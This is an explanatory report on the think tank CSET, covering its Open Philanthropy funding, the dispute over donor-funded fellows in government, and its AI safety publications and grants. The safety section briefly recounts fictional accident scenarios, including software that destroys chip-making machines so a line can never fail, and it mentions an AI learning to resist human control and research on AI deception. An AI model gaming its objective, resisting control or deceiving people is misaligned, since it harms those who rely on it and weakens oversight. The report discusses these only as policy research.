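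In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies about the issue, including the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission, according to the committee's *Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*. In his letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz asked for the names, titles and duties of everyone working there under the Act, with copies of their agreements. He cited Politico's investigation and a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the NSC and the Defense and Commerce departments. He concluded from such cases that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" to weaken their competitors.

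Cruz's evidence was thin. The administration had reported finishing all the tasks due within 180 days under Biden's executive order on AI, while hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suggested that borrowed staff might have done the rest, but he also listed other possibilities, such as giving existing employees more work, and had no figures to show which was right. He did not mention CSET or Buchanan in the letter. Moskovitz was an investor in an AI company, which gave him an interest in the rules, but that did not mean the fellows he was said to be funding worked for "large AI technology companies".

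Cruz's complaint about secrecy was better supported. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the federal personnel office lacked complete and accurate data on how agencies used the Act, as Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) notes. The auditors also saw advantages in the programme. But without complete data, outsiders can't tell how many borrowed officials cost their employers nothing, as Buchanan apparently did, and how many work in government at a donor's expense. A records request settled the question for one prominent official, but only five years after he started.

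### The Horizon Institute

A donor can pay for work inside government through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people in technology policy and places them in government and think tanks. Horizon is separate from CSET, but its co-founder and senior director for programmes had both worked there, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members worry about catastrophes from AI. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others in the White House and the Defense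 and Commerce departments.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because it lets the AI industry put staff into Congress who may write AI laws. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows "span the ideological spectrum", and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. It also says it doesn't screen applicants for their views. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of export controls or of effective altruism. Some fellows have also published essays against heavy AI regulation.

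Horizon's reply addresses the suspicion that it gives fellows orders fairly well, but it is weaker on how free labour changes what an office has time to do. A senator with a fellow who knows about chips can write a chip bill that the office might otherwise not have written. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Even if the fellow did, Banks himself chose to introduce the bill.

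Fellows can also move into CSET. In 2022, one fellow from Open Philanthropy's own technology policy fellowship worked at CSET, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. That placement is not an example of CSET staff entering government.

### How open the funder was

Open Philanthropy had published its goal of preparing people for policy jobs well before anyone complained about it, so Lazzaro's description of its influence as covert is unfair to the CSET grant. The funder disclosed much less about where particular fellows went. It gave Georgetown $246,564 in December 2021 for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)*, and another $239,061 the next year. Its grant pages don't name the fellows or the offices where they worked, so readers can't use them to link the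 money to anyone's job in government.

Open Philanthropy also kept supporting Matheny after he left the White House to run RAND, a large research institute, giving RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. He put the money into a research fund and another programme to train people in technology policy. Open Philanthropy said that his past work, including in the White House, had impressed it. Nobody has shown that the hope of such a gift affected any decision Matheny made in office. Still, other officials could see that a funder with strong views on AI policy was willing to back people whose government work it admired.

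Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from AI by October 2023. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) as well as CSET, and one of its grantees gave money to a new institute that worked with CNAS on AI policy. Matsakis thought lawmakers should also listen to people outside this "bubble". That could take officials some effort, because anyone seeking a second opinion on CSET's advice might easily have asked another Open Philanthropy grantee.

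## CSET's safety work and the criticism of its direction

Open Philanthropy funded CSET because of the risks from transformative AI, but CSET never made those risks its main subject. It planned to spend its first two years studying national competitiveness, flows of talent and knowledge, and how AI relates to other technologies, according to the entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. CSET also published on AI safety and later paid outside teams for technical research. That work fits the funder's reasons better than most of CSET's writing on chips, but it is harder to connect to any government action.

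### Explaining how AI fails

Toner and Tim Rudner, a machine learning researcher, wrote a series of five short briefs for CSET called *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Three were out by July 2021. In the overview, they write that engineers can show that an aircraft's control systems have an extremely low chance of failure, but nobody can yet give a similar guarantee for a machine learning system, which may fail when it meets a situation its designers didn't foresee. They divide the problem into three parts. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, assurance means that its human operators can analyse and understand it, and specification means that its behaviour matches what its designer intended.

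A month before the renewal, Arnold and Toner (2021) applied the same categories in *AI Accidents*, crediting them to DeepMind's safety team. They described twelve fictional accidents, most based on real incidents and all involving technology that existed or soon would. In one failure of robustness, a US missile-defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar, think they are under attack and order a strike. In a failure of specification, a chip factory programs its software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software destroys the machines that make the chips, so the packaging line never starts and can't break down. In a failure of assurance, software that routes ambulances in New York starts sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens. Dispatchers notice but don't step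 in, because the software's strange decisions have always worked out before.

Arnold and Toner thought severe accidents were more likely where competitors are rushing, where systems act too fast for people to intervene, and where many parts depend on each other in hidden ways. Untrained or distracted users add to the danger, as does running one model in many places at once. They wanted the government to collect reports of accidents and near misses, as it does in aviation, and to fund safety research. They also proposed a national testbed for stress-testing AI systems, and cooperation with other countries, perhaps even with China.

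Danzig had recommended much the same, and Open Philanthropy had worried about such accidents in 2019. The scenarios show how an accident could happen but not how likely it is, and most involve fairly narrow systems. Arnold and Toner mention only in passing that an AI system might learn to resist human control during training. But Open Philanthropy was also concerned about narrow systems. In the 2020 essay, it gave the example of a few limited AI systems causing a large nuclear war by mistake after the United States and Russia have automated key parts of their nuclear command. Muehlhauser hoped this was very unlikely, but the missile-defence scenario is similar.

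These publications mostly explained other people's research. Toner and Acharya (2022) did more research of their own in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, using CSET's map of scientific publications to examine work on robustness, interpretability (understanding why a system acts as it does) and reward learning (getting a system to learn what it should aim for). In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner recalled that a government agency had used a CSET explainer to choose between terms such as "generative AI" and "foundation models" in an influential policy document. If her account is right, at least one explainer reached people who write policy, though the effect she described was on their choice of terms.

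### Signals between rivals

*Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published in October 2023, is about the danger that rivals will misread each other. A promise to use AI carefully is easy to make, so a rival has little reason to believe it. The brief recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that would lose the sender money, reputation or political standing if it didn't follow through. It applies four kinds of costly signal from the scholarly literature to AI.

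| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | From the start | Building large test facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Up front, though it can offset the cost later | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

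They then examined three cases: military AI, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' release of large language models. They concluded that talk of democratic AI conveys a commitment to certain values, but can alienate partners who don't share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. They advised governments to practise using such signals in tabletop exercises and to discuss them with both allies and competitors.

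In the case study on language models, Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. They thought this showed a willingness to avoid the corner-cutting that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so the comparison is hard to call self-serving on her part, but it did favor a company in which Moskovitz, CSET's main donor, still held a stake.

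Of CSET's safety publications, this one comes closest to Open Philanthropy's 2019 worry about crises between rivals. But it applies a theory to examples and does not test whether a Chinese official would read any of these signals as intended. There may also be an earlier obstacle, as Toner told ChinaTalk that the two countries had not agreed on what the problem was. She said that even the Chinese organisers of a discussion she attended disagreed about whether to focus on superintelligence alone or on AI development more broadly.

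### Grants for technical research

CSET does most of its research in-house, but it also pays outside teams for technical work. CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* describes the funding programme, which Toner has directed. The programme probably began after the renewal, since Toner's only title in July 2021 was director of strategy. Its first call, *Call for research ideas*, offered up to $750,000 per project for work on whether anyone can assure the safety of general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings.

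CSET names nine grantees, and at least seven of them were working on the reliability, risks or oversight of advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, studied how to measure and reduce deception by AI systems. Percy Liang and Daniel Ho at Stanford asked how much access to a model an auditor needs for a meaningful audit. A team at Berkeley worked to define which risks from the most advanced models are intolerable. Rudner, Toner's co-author on *Key Concepts*, had a grant to study how language models can express uncertainty. The other two grants were further from the funder's concerns, with one for security reporting at the Python Software Foundation and one for an international project on the effects of algorithms.

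A third call, still open when CSET last updated its description, is about the risks of frontier models that companies use internally. It directly concerns advanced AI, since a developer may use its strongest systems for its own work before anyone outside the company has seen them.

The programme is the best evidence that CSET served the funder's purpose directly, but it was small. If all nine grantees had received the maximum of $750,000, the total would be $6.75 million, or about 7% of what Open Philanthropy had given CSET by August 2021. The actual total could be lower if some received less, or higher if CSET's list of grantees is incomplete. CSET calls the programme "multimillion dollar". Open Philanthropy could also have funded these researchers directly, as it did many others, so CSET's contribution was mainly to choose questions that mattered to policymakers.

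### Sempere's evaluation

Outsiders had little information for judging CSET as a whole. In June 2021, two months before the renewal, Nuño Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* reviewed CSET and several other groups that effective altruists support. Longtermists believe that protecting the far future is a central moral priority. Sempere read part of CSET's research and seven pieces of testimony, five to congressional committees and two to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The testimony mattered because Open Philanthropy had feared in 2019 that CSET might provoke premature regulation.

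Sempere found the testimony thoughtful and mostly careful. He thought it was unlikely to have done harm, because the Trump administration already seemed set to punish China. He couldn't tell whether it had changed any policy.

Judging by Sempere's summaries, safety was a modest part of the testimony. A witness who said he worked for OpenAI gave the fullest account of how AI systems go wrong, and another witness gave his affiliation as the Center for the Governance of AI. Of the other five, one discussed how attackers could hack AI systems. Another warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee of grave risks from putting AI into critical systems without checking that it was trustworthy, and also recommended export controls and other ways for the United States to stay competitive.

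Sempere mainly praised CSET's ability to grow. It worked within the Washington mainstream and didn't look specifically for effective altruists, so it could hire much faster than other organisations he knew, but the people it hired might not share longtermist aims. He also worried that CSET's work on chips and skilled immigrants, though positive, assumed the United States was in an AI race with China. And because CSET favoured openness to foreign talent, which Republicans were less likely to support, it might come to look partisan.

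Sempere relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's judgment because CSET had no annual review to start from and he found the routes from research to policy "fuzzy and uncertain". He gave weight to the funder's original reasons and to the extra $8 million it had given in January 2021. Without that continued support, he wrote, he would still have guessed that the work was valuable but would have been "fairly uncertain" that it was a comparatively good bet.

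Sempere reasonably deferred to Open Philanthropy, which may well have known things it couldn't publish. But his favourable conclusion isn't independent support for the renewal, because part of his evidence that CSET was worth paying for was that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay. He also warned readers against using his evaluations for real decisions, and reported significant errors in two similar reviews he had done earlier.

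Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, was another early supporter. According to the EA Forum, it recommended CSET as one of four organisations in a report on safeguarding the long-term future, first published in January 2019 and updated in December 2020. Like Sempere's review, the report came too early to measure what the renewal bought. Later attention may have been thin, since the forum's entry still named Matheny as director when it was last edited in July 2022, sixteen months after he had left.

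CSET has since begun to fill the gap that Sempere noticed by publishing reports such as its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and *2025 Annual Report* (2026). An outside evaluator could start with these, but they can't replace an independent review because CSET is reporting on itself.

### The charge of drift

Sempere's worry about hiring proved largely right, at least by longtermist standards. Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, and "AGI-pilled" people take its early arrival very seriously. She said CSET had studied how AI improves with scale and how to test systems by attacking them, but had not worked on AGI as such. Critics in Politico had feared that Open Philanthropy's network was too preoccupied with distant catastrophes. That criticism fits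 CSET badly, whether or not it was fair to the fellows in Congress.

Toner's favourite examples of CSET's work were its studies of Chinese military AI contracts, the Pentagon's adoption of AI and ways to manage biological risks from AI, along with its older work on investment controls and its explainers. Only the research on biological risks was mainly about a possible catastrophe.

The staff list in CSET's *Our Team* is another rough measure. Thirteen people, not counting affiliates and non-resident fellows, have short descriptions that name a research subject. Three work on AI and cybersecurity, three on the workforce, two on military or national security uses of AI, two on biotechnology, two on Chinese technology and one on AI standards and testing. Most of the other researchers' descriptions don't name a subject, and some of the cybersecurity team's work may overlap with safety. Even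 so, the list gives little sign that the main donor's chief concern was transformative AI.

CSET put competitiveness first from the beginning, so "drift" is probably the wrong word for this. It also had a practical reason to talk about rivalry with China. Toner recalled that when AI researchers objected to the idea of a race in about 2017, US security officials were already organising their work around competition with China, and AI was only a small part of that. Arguments that AI in particular was not a race seemed irrelevant to them. A think tank that ignored their concerns would have had little influence, but adopting an audience's assumptions can also strengthen them. CSET's safety papers partly answer this objection, which applies more strongly to its advice on chips.

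Open Philanthropy had a reply to the complaint that CSET was too concerned with the near term. In the 2020 essay, it said that much of its money would go to immediate, tractable issues if the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual results of transformative AI, "regardless of whether a given grantee has any interest in transformative AI". Berger and Oehlsen later called it "a feature of our approach, not a bug" that the funder had knowingly supported people who disagreed about the risks.

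That is a sensible way to fund a young field, but it isn't enough to justify a particular grant, because almost all competent research on AI policy might improve later outcomes. The funder has to explain why it expects this of a particular grantee. In 2019 it counted Matheny's outlook in favour of the first grant, so it can't easily treat the staff's outlook as irrelevant to the second.

Toner's better defence was that CSET bases its work on evidence, and for years the systems researchers could test were far from the AGI that worried people. By 2025, she thought the gap had narrowed enough for CSET to study current systems and extrapolate. She was hiring someone to work on frontier AI and hoped to do more in that area. This explains the earlier caution fairly well, but it also means CSET was only expanding this work after the renewal's three-year term had ended, when companies had already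 built much of the technology the funder had wanted governments to prepare for.

### After the renewal money

The three-year term ended in August 2024, though CSET had expected the money to last through 2025. Murdick led CSET until September 2, 2025, when Toner became interim executive director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She was still interim when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*, but CSET has since dropped "interim" from her title.

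Toner's appointment brought CSET's leadership closer to the funder's original concerns. She once worked for the funder and describes herself as coming from the AI safety community. In July 2025 CSET held a workshop on whether AI could automate AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each advance speeds up the next. Toner told ChinaTalk that she leaned towards "jagged" progress, with AI excellent at some tasks and poor at others, which would give governments more time to adapt. But she wanted CSET to take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, and promised a paper on it.

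National security is still central to CSET. Its new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe, came from the US Navy department, where she led strategic assessments. Before that, she co-founded an institute at Johns Hopkins University for making autonomous systems trustworthy, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*, so her background covers both sides of CSET's work. In August 2026, CSET's *Outpaced* recommended ways to get American technology to the armed forces faster and more securely. A month later, CSET was looking for someone to lead research on how the United States, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively, according to its job posting, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*.

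CSET is about the same size as it was in 2021. In CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*, Toner speaks of a 50-person team. Its current funding is less clear. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million, but the 2019 and 2021 grants are enough to explain that. The list is undated and doesn't use Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving, so it doesn't show whether the funder has renewed its support.

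The Hewlett Foundation, Google's charity Google.org and the Musk Foundation are among the donors that have given CSET between $1 million and $10 million. Apple and a safety fund linked to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, have given smaller amounts. A wider group of donors makes CSET less dependent on one billionaire's priorities, but some of this money comes from companies with a stake in the policies CSET studies. Replacing Open Philanthropy's funding would also take many gifts. The Hewlett Foundation's one-year grant of $275,000 in October 2024 was about 2% of what the renewal had provided annually.
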